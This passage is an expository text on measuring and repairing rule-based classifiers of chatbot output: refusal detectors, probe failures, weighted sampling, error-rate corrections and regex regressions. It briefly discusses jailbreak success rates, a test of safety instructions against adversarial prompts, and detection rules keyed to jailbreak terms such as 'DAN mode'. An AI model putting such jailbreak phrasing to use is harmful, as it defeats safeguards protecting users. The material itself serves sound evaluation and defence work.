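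The window was a worse fit for step-by-step reasoning, where a model may write several sentences before answering. The rules failed to classify 20 of Qwen's 60 step-by-step responses and 24 of Llama's. Alam concludes that these rules cannot properly measure unfairness in step-by-step answers.

### Which results changed

Alam recalculated the study's results with both versions of the rules. The table shows the main effects of masking, including the effect of masking heads that the method associates with refusing. Masking those heads should make a model refuse less often, so it tests whether the experiment can detect an effect.

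| Result | Original rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: change in unfair share after masking the selected heads | +2.5 points | +1.3 points |
| Llama: change in unfair share after masking the selected heads | +10.6 points | +8.6 points |
| Qwen: responses that became unfair after masking the refusal heads | 9 | 8 |
| Llama: responses that became unfair after masking the refusal heads | 13 | 13 |
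| Qwen: unfair share under random masks | 65.4% to 100% | 64.1% to 100% |
| Llama: unfair share under random masks | 63.1% to 88.4% | 60.3% to 88.6% |

The main conclusion did not change. Masking the selected heads did not reduce unfairness under either version of the rules, and none of the four changes in the table's first two rows was statistically significant. The effect on Qwen halved, but only from a net change of two responses to one across 80 questions. The selected heads also stayed the same.

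The evidence from the refusal heads became slightly weaker in one case. Han and colleagues' description of the method leaves some details open, so Alam repeated the test on Qwen with heads chosen under another reading of it. Under the original rules, eight responses went from fair to unfair and none went from unfair to fair. Under the repaired rules, one went from unfair to fair, and the p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.039.

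Alam also rescored everything with a variant designed to catch responses that disclaim and then choose, such as "I can't generalise, but I'd say men". This variant had agreed with 96.2% of the hand labels on its development sample but only 90% on the 30 held-out responses, no better than the original rules, and it had labelled one unfair response "fair". The main conclusions still held. However, the variant uses the same list of refusal phrases and the same rule about opening with a group's name, so it is likely to make many of the same mistakes. Alam therefore describes the rescoring as a test of one design choice, not as confirmation by an independent labeller.

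Alam also could not tell whether the selected heads respond to bias or simply to words such as "women". In an experiment where Qwen had to answer in one short sentence, the label "unfair" coincided with the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 responses. This is partly built into the rules, which can only return "unfair" by matching a group's name. But the fair answers also rarely named a group, and 12 of 13 used wording like "not determined by gender" instead. A more accurate labeller would not have solved this problem, because a model that picks a group in one short sentence nearly always has to name it.

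## From probe failures to error rates and research findings

The refusal detector got five of its ten probes wrong, but this doesn't mean it mislabels half of a chatbot's replies, because the tester chose the probes and could have produced almost any failure rate by choosing others. Adding 40 ordinary replies such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would lower the rate to 10%, and dropping the five probes the detector got right would raise it to 100%.

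An error rate in use depends on two sets of numbers. Suppose the inputs fall into kinds, such as replies that say "sorry" out of sympathy. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of all inputs, and the classifier is wrong about a share eₖ of that kind, then

error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

Probes give information about the e's but not the w's, because the tester chooses how many probes of each kind to write.

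### What a failed probe can prove

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a system makes any errors at all, someone can collect them into a test set on which it scores zero. That score shows only that the system is imperfect. Similar systems will also do badly on the set, whatever their ability. Even a careful person could score zero on a test set made up of items on which they disagree with the majority, since people disagree about many language tasks for good reasons.

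Bowman's argument concerns learned language models and test sets made of examples that some model gets wrong, but it applies equally to written rules. Bowman found papers that made the mistake of citing scores on such sets without mentioning how people had collected the items. One of these papers concluded that language models ignore negation.

Bowman treats using these sets to compare systems as a separate question. Such comparisons can be misleading if the probes target only one of the systems. Suppose two detectors each mislabel 5% of replies, and their errors are unrelated. On a test set made up of the first detector's errors, the first scores 0% and the second about 95%, although they are equally accurate in use.

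The failure rate also depends on how many attempts count as one test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. But its own method had 392 attempts at each request, with a scoring model picking the most promising response, while the older method had one. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Similarly, if the refusal detector misses 5% of paraphrased refusals, and a tester writes 50 paraphrases of each refusal and counts any miss as a failure, the failure rate will be about 92%.

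A failed probe, if valid, still refutes any claim that a rule always works, though not a claim that it works 99% of the time. For example, if someone claims that every refusal contains one of the detector's three phrases, the reply "That is not something I'll help with" disproves the claim, however rare such replies are. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt tests that serve as an "existence proof" from their criticism of success rates.

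A failure is also evidence only about the version tested. In 2017, Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to passages and cut one question-answering system's score from 81 to 39. Bowman complains that researchers kept citing these results as if they described current systems, though by 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same altered passages. Rule-based classifiers can change even faster, since a rule's author can add a phrase in a minute.

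The effect of a fault is easier to measure in a rule than in a learned model. The detector labels every reply containing "sorry" a refusal, so its error rate on those replies is the share that are answers. Once a probe has exposed the fault, the tester can find out how much it matters by checking real replies that contain the word.

### Searching real data for each failure

Suppose a chatbot has written 10,000 replies, and the detector has flagged 1,000 of them as refusals. A probe has shown that the detector misses "I'm unable to", so the tester searches the 9,000 unflagged replies for "unable to" and finds 240. Some will be answers, such as "If you are unable to sleep, try reading." The tester labels a random 60 of the 240, and 45 of them (75%) are refusals, so the detector has missed about 180 refusals with this wording.

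The same procedure works for false positives. The tester can search the flagged replies for "sorry to hear", label a sample, and estimate how many expressions of sympathy the detector has counted as refusals. A pattern that the detector misclassifies in every probe but that never occurs in 10,000 replies can wait, while one that accounts for 180 errors is probably worth fixing.

If the tester counts each reply only once, the number of errors found is a lower bound on the total. Alam's search found errors in 1.5% of the stored responses, but the original rules disagreed with about 16% of the hand labels in the later blind sample.

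### Sampling flagged and unflagged items

To estimate the total, the tester needs random samples that do not depend on any list of suspected failures. A single random sample of all replies would work, but with 1,000 of 10,000 replies flagged, a sample of 200 would contain only about 20 flagged ones. Sampling flagged and unflagged replies separately lets the tester choose how many of each to label.

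Suppose the tester labels 100 of the 1,000 flagged replies and finds 90 refusals, then labels 100 of the 9,000 unflagged replies and finds 3 refusals. Each labelled reply in the first sample stands for 10 flagged replies, and each in the second stands for 90 unflagged replies.

| | Replies | Labelled | Refusals in the sample | Weight | Estimated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
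| Unflagged | 9,000 | 100 | 3 | 90 | 270 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 93 | | 1,170 |

Precision is 90/100, or 90%. Recall is 900/1,170, or 77%. A tester who forgot the weights would calculate recall as 90/93, or 97%, and the share of refusals as 93/200, or 46.5%, instead of 11.7%.

The recall estimate is much less certain than the precision estimate because it depends heavily on those three missed refusals. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 100 runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, or about 90 to 760 missed refusals. Even if the figure of 900 were exact, recall could be anywhere from 54% to 91%. Labelling 400 unflagged replies and finding 12 refusals would narrow that range to 66% to 85%. The earlier search also helps, since about 180 missed refusals that say "unable to" would rule out a recall much above 85%.

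*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes this kind of sampling for searches that must miss very little, such as finding documents for a civil lawsuit. A tester can sample the two groups at different rates, and can divide each group further if some parts are likely to contain more true cases. In the example, the 240 replies containing "unable to" could form their own group.

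Weighting a sample to match the population can change a published result substantially. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looks for security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents. Packages containing scripts made up 11.5% of the population but 40% of the study's deliberately unbalanced sample. In that sample, 38.7% of packages had a vulnerability, and weighting reduced the figure to 27.3%. The study's main count also excluded packages that its classifier labeled uncertain. Human reviewers checked 50 of these and found 22 real vulnerabilities, so a classifier with an "uncertain" label needs a sample of those cases as well as samples of its positives and negatives.

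Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, shows how much can depend on a few labels. The study examines how many of the security rules that developers write for the coding agent Claude Code have a matching built-in control, such as a setting that blocks a command. A keyword extractor picked out 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" and "never", and a language model sorted them into three groups. Two security practitioners then labelled 60 passages from each group.

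| The model's label | Passages | Weight of each labelled passage |
|---|---|---|
| Not a security rule | 3,791 | 63.18 |
| Security rule without a matching control | 726 | 12.10 |
| Security rule with a matching control | 144 | 2.40 |

The model's recall for security rules, estimated from the weighted labels, was 67%. This implies the practitioners found about six security rules among the 60 passages in the first group. Those six passages represent roughly 380 of an estimated 1,160 security rules, which helps explain why the 95% interval for recall is so wide, from 52% to 87%.

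According to the model, 16.6% of the security rules had a matching control, but the weighted estimate was 4.4%. Much of that drop comes from a stricter definition of a match. One practitioner who used a looser definition got 14.3%.

The keyword extractor had selected the 4,661 passages, so sampling them could not show what it had missed. To measure that, one practitioner read 50 whole files without seeing the extractor's output and found 95 security rules. The extractor had caught 63 of them (66%). Many of the rules it missed were plain statements with none of the keywords. When a program filters the data before the classifier runs, the sample of unflagged items has to include items the filter discarded.

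If true cases are very rare, a random sample of unflagged items may contain none. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a regex to find police crash reports that mention pregnancy or harm to a fetus. To estimate what the regex missed, the study uses a model to screen the unmatched reports, and people check those it marks. This saves a lot of reading, but cases that both the regex and the model miss remain uncounted. The study combines results from all years because one chance finding can change a single year's rate severalfold.

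### The Model Context Protocol scanner

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) applied this sort of sampling to a security scanner. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets language models use outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that provides such tools. The scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers with 31 patterns covering eight types of weakness. It flagged 15.2% of the servers for at least one weakness and 11.14% for at least one that Kraishan rated high severity.

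Kraishan labelled 414 items by hand: 42 findings for each of seven types of weakness, or 294 in total, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The eighth type, hidden instructions in a tool's description, produced no findings to label. Of the 294 findings, 165 were real, a pooled precision of 0.56, but precision varied from 0.17 to 0.93.

| Type of weakness | Precision | Servers flagged | Corrected estimate |
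|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Caller's access token passed to another service | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Network access without authentication | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Unchecked request to an outside address | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Insecure handling of passwords and keys | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Over-broad permissions | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
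| Outside input that could run as a command | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The scanner did best when the matched text was enough to tell whether there was a problem. For example, a missing version number is visible on the line that declares the dependency. But whether outside input can run as a command depends on what the program does with it later, which a pattern match usually doesn't show.

Kraishan corrected each prevalence figure by multiplying it by the precision for that type of weakness. For network access without authentication, 9.57% × 0.71 is about 6.8%. The corrected figures for the high-severity types add up to roughly 7.6% of servers, down from 11.14%. Adding them is reasonable because few servers had more than one type of weakness.

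The pooled precision of 0.56 would have been the wrong number to use because it gives all seven types equal weight, although the scanner flagged 1,373 servers for the most common type and only 98 for the rarest. Precision is about 0.68 when weighted by the number of servers flagged for each type. Multiplying 11.14% by the pooled precision would have given 6.2%.

The correction removes false positives but does not add missed cases. Kraishan reports recall of 0.94 to 1.00 within the labelled sample and calls the miss rate small because only 2 of the 120 unflagged files checked contained a real weakness. But this recall is unweighted, like the 97% in the refusal example. The scanner read 248,817 files and produced 4,719 findings, so at least 244,000 files were unflagged. If the 120 were a random sample of those, 2 misses would imply about 4,000 files with a missed weakness, and the lower end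 of the 95% interval would still be more than 1,000.

Both misses involved passing on access tokens, a type for which the scanner had flagged only 98 servers. Its recall for that type could therefore be far below the 0.94 measured in the sample. Kraishan calls the corrected figures lower bounds, and the true figure for this type may be many times higher.

### Correcting a measured rate

Multiplying by precision works only when the class is about as common in the data as in the labelled sample, because precision falls as a class becomes rarer. Another correction uses sensitivity (r), which is another name for recall, and specificity (s), the share of negatives that the classifier leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is therefore 1 − s.

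Let π be the true rate and m the share of inputs that the classifier flags. The flagged inputs consist of true cases that it catches and negatives that it flags by mistake:

m = rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives

m = (1 − s) + (r + s − 1)π

and solving for π gives

π = (m + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the refusal example, r is 0.769, s is 0.989 and m is 10%, which gives the estimated true rate of 11.7%.

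The detector undercounted refusals there, but a classifier with the same kinds of error can also overcount. The measured rate equals the true rate π only when false positives and false negatives cancel out, at π = (1 − s)/(2 − r − s). With a sensitivity r of 95% and a specificity s of 98%, that happens when 29% of replies are refusals. The detector reports too many refusals below that rate and too few above it.

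For rare classes, false positives distort the measured rate more than missed items do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of items. A false-positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate, whereas a recall of 90% lowers it by only a tenth.

The formula can correct a very low rate only if the tester knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 95% and the false-positive rate is 1%, so the classifier flags about 1.1% of items. A tester who finds 3 false positives among 300 negatives estimates the false-positive rate correctly, but the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. The low end gives a corrected rate of about 0.8%, eight times the true rate, and the high end gives a negative rate. *Counting the Uncounted* likewise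 calls the corrected count meaningless for a class with a prevalence near one in a thousand, unless specificity is almost perfect.

The denominator, r + s − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags positives and negatives equally often. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, the correction becomes unstable when J is small. The approximate variance of the corrected rate shows why:

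[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − π)²s(1 − s)/n₀ + π²r(1 − r)/n₁] / J²

Here n is the number of items the classifier labels, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of hand-labelled negatives and true cases. Running the classifier on more data shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on the number of hand labels. For a fairly accurate classifier with similar false-positive and false-negative rates and a measured rate of 10%, the best split of hand labels is about nine negatives for every true case.

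Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with 1,000 classified items and 200 hand-labelled ones. Ordinary 95% intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The correction isn't always worthwhile, because the tester could instead label the same number of randomly chosen items and ignore the classifier. Lee and colleagues show that in large samples, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction gives the less variable estimate only if both are above about 85%. A tester who can label the data being studied can also use the flagged and unflagged samples described earlier. The correction is most useful when the labels come from another dataset with a different prevalence.

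It then assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both datasets. This is more plausible than assuming equal precision, but it can easily be false for written rules. Young's regexes for detecting acknowledged hints missed few of one model's acknowledgements but almost half of another's.

### Comparing two groups

Research findings are often comparisons, such as whether one chatbot refuses more than another. If a classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, the term (1 − s) cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other:

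m_A − m_B = J(π_A − π_B)

The measured difference has the right sign but is too small. With a J of 0.7, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7. A study might therefore miss a real effect, but only sampling error would make it report one in the wrong direction.

That protection disappears when the error rates differ. Suppose chatbot A refuses 20% of requests and chatbot B refuses 10%. A often says "I'm unable to", which is not on the detector's list, while B nearly always says "I can't". In the last row of the table, B also apologises often when it answers.

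| Error rates | Sensitivity, A and B | False-positive rate, A and B | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75%, 75% | 5%, 5% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Unequal sensitivity | 50%, 95% | 5%, 5% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Both unequal | 50%, 95% | 5%, 10% | 14.0% | 18.5% |

The second row hides a twofold difference, and the third reverses it. A larger sample would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

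A grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look more harmful than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each produce harmful responses half the time and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% if the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. They also mention a real case in which rule-based and language-model graders often misclassified a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare on other models.

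Expert labels can make such a reversal visible in practice. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites, and compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own rules. The rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of 55.9%. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave it. The table shows success rates on two of the benchmarks.

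| Benchmark | Graded by | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Experts | 42.3% | 33.3% |
| WebArena | Rules | 25.6% | 29.5% |
| VisualWebArena | Experts | 35.9% | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Rules | 17.4% | 17.4% |

On WebArena, the rules lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 17 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by fewer than 4, which put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. On VisualWebArena, they completely hid a 14-point difference. The samples are small, however. The WebArena percentages are consistent with a set of 78 tasks, in which case Qwen2.5-VL's lead under the rules would be only three tasks.

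Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, reanalysed the expert labels from AgentRewardBench and confirmed that the rules reverse the order of these two agents, even though the experts rated them nine points apart. But reversals were uncommon: Li compared every pair of agents under 15 automatic graders, most of them language models, and found the wrong order in 4 of 90 comparisons.

Li also gives a formula for when a reversal can happen, building on work on misclassification from 1954 and 1977. Let Δr and Δf be B's sensitivity and false-positive rate minus A's. Then

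m_B − m_A = J_A(π_B − π_A) + δ, where δ = Δr·π_B + Δf(1 − π_B)

The first part is the true difference, shrunk as before. The second part, δ, comes from the unequal errors. The measured difference has the wrong sign if δ has the opposite sign to the first part and is larger in magnitude. In the last row of the chatbot table, the first part is 0.45 × (−10), or −4.5 points, and δ is 9 points, so B appears to refuse 4.5 points more often than A. Small true differences are the easiest to reverse, because even a small δ can outweigh them.

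Correcting B's rate with error rates measured on A can make it less accurate. The corrected rate is off by δ/J_A, which here is 9/0.45, or 20 points. The formula therefore puts B's refusal rate at 30%, when the true rate is 10% and the uncorrected rate was 18.5%. Across the AgentRewardBench comparisons, Li found that using another agent's error rates raised the average error in the measured difference from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

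A safer approach is to draw flagged and unflagged samples from each group and estimate each group's rate from its own labels. This roughly doubles the labelling for a two-way comparison. If that is impractical, a researcher can at least calculate how large δ would have to be to explain the result, and judge whether the rules could plausibly be that uneven.

### The Failure-First re-grading

In 2026, Failure First, a project that tests the safety of AI systems, published a test of whether extra safety instructions protect language models against adversarial prompts. The result depended on the grader. The project ran ten attack scenarios on three models under four conditions, which produced 120 traces, or 30 per condition. A keyword grader first classified each attack as successful or not, and a large language model later graded the same traces.

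| Safety instructions | Attack success, keyword grader | Attack success, LLM grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| One line | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Five rules | 40.0% | 3.3% |
| Procedure for detecting attacks | 30.0% | 6.7% |

One line of instructions reduced attack success by 10 points when measured with the keyword grader and by almost 27 points with the LLM grader. Which instructions worked best also depended on the grader.

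Failure First notes that the keyword grader inflated the rates more when the models had safety instructions. Some of that would happen even if the grader's error rates were the same in every condition, because a condition with fewer successful attacks has more failed ones to miscount. If the LLM grader were always right, and the keyword grader caught every successful attack but also flagged a quarter of the failed ones, the keyword grader would report 50%, 30%, 27.5% and 30%. The first and last figures match the table. The middle two are 10 and 12.5 points too low, a difference of only three or four traces in each condition.

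The table is therefore good evidence that the keyword grader can hide much of a difference between conditions, but only weak evidence that its error rates varied between them. It is also uncertain whether the instructions work, because the sample is small and Failure First reports that no difference between conditions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The LLM grader is not ground truth either, and may make more mistakes in some conditions than in others. There are only 120 traces, so people could label all of them by hand.

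## Repairing a rule and what the repair costs

When a fault causes enough errors to be worth fixing, the rule's author has to edit the rule, and the edit can cause new problems. It can swap one type of error for the other, or cause errors on inputs that the old version classified correctly. It usually makes the rules longer and harder to follow. It can also fit the rules to the probes that exposed the fault without improving accuracy on other inputs.

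### What each edit can do

Adding a required condition or an exception to a rule can remove inputs from the set it matches but can't add any, so the change can't catch a refusal that the detector used to miss. Adding an alternative can catch missed refusals, but every input that matched before still matches, so any false alarms remain.

| Edit | Matches | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
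|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a required condition or an exception | only lost | same or lower | same or lower | could go either way |
| Add an alternative | only gained | same or higher | same or higher | could go either way |

Tightening a rule raises its precision if the removed flags were correct less often than the rule's flags overall, and broadening it lowers precision if the new flags are correct less often than the existing ones.

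These limits apply to a single rule, and the effect on the final label can be the opposite. Suppose a list of rules first labels any reply containing "here is" as an answer, then looks for "I can't" to detect refusals. If the author tightens the first rule to "here is the", the reply "Here is why I can't help with that" no longer matches it and reaches the second rule, so the detector flags one more refusal. Adding an alternative to an exception also has the opposite effect, because it tightens the rule that the exception belongs to.

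Moving the "I can't" rule above the "here is" rule can only add refusal labels. Some of the new labels will be right, as for "Here is why I can't help with that", and others will be wrong, as for "Here is the letter: I can't accept the post". Rearranging several rules at once can both add and remove refusal labels.

Many real revisions both add and remove conditions. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, examined 6,859 histories of security rules from Sigma, a community project, and from the software company Splunk. Among rules whose matching logic had changed, about 56% had both gained and lost conditions, usually within a single revision.

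Broadening a rule sometimes requires adding an exception too. One Sigma rule detects renamed copies of well-known Windows programs by comparing the name stored inside a program's file with the file's name on disk. When the maintainers added pwsh, a newer version of PowerShell, to the programs the rule covers, they also added an exception for files called pwsh.exe. Without the exception, the rule would have flagged ordinary uses of the program.

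Other edits change what a rule matches without broadening or narrowing it. The maintainers of a rule about Windows Defender's settings switched it from one type of log entry to another. No entry belongs to both types, so the two versions have no matches in common, and tests of the old version can't be used to estimate the new one's false alarms.

### Deciding whether a repair pays

Suppose a tester labels 1,000 randomly chosen replies, of which 100 are refusals. The refusal detector flags 90 of the refusals, but also 45 of the 900 answers. Many of these false alarms have a phrase in the middle of the reply, such as "Here is the letter. Dear Ms Hall, I cannot accept the post." The author decides to require that one of the three phrases start within the first 20 characters:

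`^.{0,19}(sorry|i cannot|i can't)`

The `^` matches the start of the reply, and `.{0,19}` allows up to 19 characters before the phrase. The new condition removes 37 false alarms but also 10 correct flags, such as the one on "Your draft reads well. I can't send it for you, though."

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Answers flagged | 45 | 8 |
| Precision | 90/135 = 67% | 80/88 = 91% |
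| Recall | 90/100 = 90% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Total errors | 55 | 28 |

The repair cuts the number of errors by almost half, but this total counts a miss and a false alarm equally. The repair removes 37 false alarms and adds 10 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. It might suit someone who reads every flagged reply by hand, but it might not suit someone looking for users whom a chatbot wrongly turned away.

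The threshold also depends on how common refusals are. If the repair lowers the false-positive rate by Δf and recall by Δr, and the prevalence is π, it pays when

M/F < Δf(1 − π) / (Δr·π)

Here Δf is 37/900, or 4.1 percentage points, and Δr is 10 points. If refusals made up 1% of replies instead of 10%, the repair would be worthwhile as long as a miss was less than about 41 times as bad as a false alarm. If they made up half, a miss would have to be less than 0.41 times as bad. The same edit can therefore improve results for one chatbot and worsen them for another that refuses more often.

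The figure of 3.7 is uncertain because it depends on only the 47 replies whose labels changed. Of these, 37 (79%) were corrections, with a Wilson interval from 65% to 88%, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 7.3. An author who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm needs more labels before deciding.

### Facebook's two sets of COVID-19 rules

An organisation can keep two versions of a rule instead of settling on one balance between false positives and false negatives. *Regular Expressions for Fast-response COVID-19 Text Classification* (Markov, Liu and Vagner, 2021) describes how Facebook used regexes to find posts and searches about COVID-19. The strict version covered 66 languages and accepted only names for the virus or the illness. The broad version covered 11 languages and accepted many more words. Facebook's search needed the strict version, but a looser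 one was acceptable for uses such as ranking posts.

Words such as "virus" match too much on their own, so the broad tier put weak keywords into two groups and required one from each, usually within 80 characters of each other. With 50 words in one group and 13 in the other, a clause covers 650 pairs in either order. Adding a pair of words broadens the rule, but each word still needs a match from the other group.

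| English posts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tier | 99.56% | 55.56% |
| Broad tier | 94.99% | 93.58% |

These figures imply that for every 1,000 posts that are actually about COVID-19, the strict tier catches 556 and raises about 2 false alarms, while the broad tier catches 936 and raises about 49. The broad tier therefore finds about eight more relevant posts for each extra false alarm. By the reasoning used for the refusal detector, the broad tier is the better choice unless one false alarm is worse than about eight misses.

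The comparison probably favours the regexes a little. The labellers had not developed the rules, but they could see which fragments the regexes had matched, which may have encouraged them to agree with them. The sample combined random posts with posts that either the regexes or a neural network had flagged. Unless Markov and colleagues weighted the sample to correct for this, relevant posts that both had missed would be under-represented, and recall would look too high.

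Maintainers who keep only one version of a rule may switch back and forth between a broad version and a narrow one. Long and Evans describe a Splunk rule meant to detect new administrator accounts on Windows computers. The broad version flags an account that is created or added to the administrators' group, while the narrow version requires both events. In three consecutive revisions, the maintainers went from broad to narrow and back to broad, and 13 months later they tried a mixture. Long and Evans suggest splitting the rule into two and sending their alerts to separate queues.

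Such reversals are common. Among rules with at least two revisions clearly meant to catch more or to reduce false alarms, about 56% had revisions of both kinds. However, GPT-5 inferred the purpose of those revisions from the text of the rules, and nobody measured how the alerts changed.

Another way to broaden a rule is to search more of the input. The CRS project (2025), which maintains rules for web application firewalls, reports a test using attacks that had evaded its rules. Applying four of the rules to one more field, the text a browser sends to identify itself, raised coverage of those attacks to 82% but also caused false positives.

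### Regressions and complexity

Tightening a rule can only introduce new misses, and broadening it can only introduce new false alarms. A revision that does both can introduce either. One change to Facebook's English regex added 2,690 matches and removed 230. Most of the common matches it removed were false alarms, such as "corona beer" and "koronadal updates", which refers to a city in the Philippines. But it also removed "convit19", which looks like a misspelling of "covid19" that the rule should have kept.

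A regression may appear far from the text that the author had in mind. An early Czech regex at Facebook contained this clause, meant to match "virus" followed by "corona" in several spellings:

`(v[iyý]r).*([ck]o[rn].[nr][ao])`

The pattern also matched the English phrase "environmental pest control". Its first part matches "vir" in "environmental", the `.*` skips any number of characters, and the second part matches "contro". Tests on Czech text alone would have missed this, but Facebook posts often mix languages. In the second part, the developers replaced the full stop, which stands for any character, with a shorter list of characters to fix the problem.

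An edit that isn't meant to change what a rule matches can still cause regressions. A Splunk rule in Long and Evans' study flags a user of Amazon's cloud service who creates an access key for someone else. When its maintainers rewrote the comparison between the two users, their first attempt reversed the condition, so the rule flagged users who created keys for themselves. Running both versions on the same log entries would have exposed the mistake, because their matches should have been identical.

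Many developers don't add tests when they repair a regex. *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs* (Wang, Brown and colleagues, 2021) studied 356 bugs that developers had fixed in projects at Apache, Mozilla, Facebook and Google. In 102 cases the regex rejected valid strings, in 36 it accepted invalid ones, and in 17 it did both, so neither tightening nor broadening alone could have fixed those 17. In 51% of the regex-related changes, developers didn't change the test code. Existing tests may have covered some of those bugs. Where they did not, a later edit could bring the bug back without anyone noticing.

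Complexity makes the next repair harder. Markov and colleagues found that regexes longer than about 80 characters were hard to read and awkward to maintain, especially in foreign languages. Facebook's English regex grew from 1.71 kilobytes in the strict tier to 4.87 in the broad one. Its running time on a 3,000-character text with no match rose from about 4 milliseconds to 14. That is still quick, so the main problem is probably that the longer regex is harder for people to understand.

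Removing old clauses isn't always safe either. Facebook built a tool that disabled each fragment of a regex in turn and measured how many matches disappeared. If two fragments match nearly the same words, each looks useless while the other is present, but deleting both loses those matches. A fragment that adds few matches may also rule out false ones. The developers therefore removed fragments one at a time or in small groups.

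### Fitting the rules to the probes

The simplest way to make a failed probe pass is to add its exact words to the rule. If the detector misses "I'm unable to open attachments", the author can add that sentence as a fourth phrase. The probe then passes, but "I'm unable to open links" still fails.

Programs that repair regexes automatically have the same problem. *TransRegex* (2020), a paper on generating and repairing regexes, warns that repair from examples can fit the examples too closely or not closely enough. It distinguishes tools that use only strings a regex should reject, those that use only strings it should accept, and those that use both.

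In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026), language models had to work out a hidden regex from labelled strings. After each guess, a program compared the guess with the hidden regex and returned counterexamples, which are strings that the two classified differently. With only a few examples, the models were more likely to write long patterns that fitted just those strings. Giving them more counterexamples largely fixed this. Telling the models to prefer simple patterns made little difference to the final success rate.

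The program could also combine counterexamples such as "S2#run" and "S8#run" into `S[0-9]#run`, which covers every string with a digit in that place. On patterns with two levels of nested repetition, this raised the success rate from 47.6% (10 of 21 patterns) to 85.7% (18 of 21). Similarly, a tester can give the author several examples of a failure along with a description, such as "misses refusals that say 'unable'". But the program could generate perfect counterexamples only because it knew the hidden regex. No regex defines a refusal exactly, so a tester has to apply a written definition instead.

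*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) revises a set of rules that search messages to a chatbot for attempts to misuse it. The revision shows how hard it can be to separate real improvement from fit to the test. The first version looked for keywords associated with known jailbreaks, such as "DAN mode" and "developer mode". In Maiorano's test, it flagged none of 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. AdvBench prompts ask for harmful things in plain language, without jailbreak vocabulary.

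The second version kept the keywords and added 19 terms such as "identity theft" and "malware". It also added regexes that match a verb such as "create" or "develop" followed by a harmful object such as "malware" or "bomb".

| Version | Where it ran | Test inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | Test script | AdvBench | 0 of 50 |
| Rewritten | Test script | AdvBench | 30 of 50 |
| Rewritten | Live monitoring system | AdvBench | 15 of 50 |
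| Rewritten | Live monitoring system | HarmBench, another set of harmful requests | 7 of 50 |
| Rewritten | Live monitoring system | Harmless prompts | 2 of 26 |

Maiorano calls AdvBench a held-out set throughout, but the first version's score of 0 out of 50 on it prompted the rewrite. Maiorano illustrates the failure with examples that include requests to "create" a guide to identity theft and to "develop" malware, and the new rules contain all of those words. The first score came from a fair test on unseen prompts. The AdvBench sample then became development data for the second version, so its 15 out of 50 probably overstates how well the rules would do on new requests.

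HarmBench is a better test of the rewritten rules, since nothing suggests that it influenced them. The rules flagged 14% of its prompts, compared with 30% for AdvBench. Maiorano attributes the lower rate to HarmBench's wider range of subjects, such as chemical synthesis and harassment, which often don't involve the verbs that the rules match. That explanation is compatible with the rules having been fitted to AdvBench, because rules built around one collection's vocabulary will do worse on prompts that use different words.

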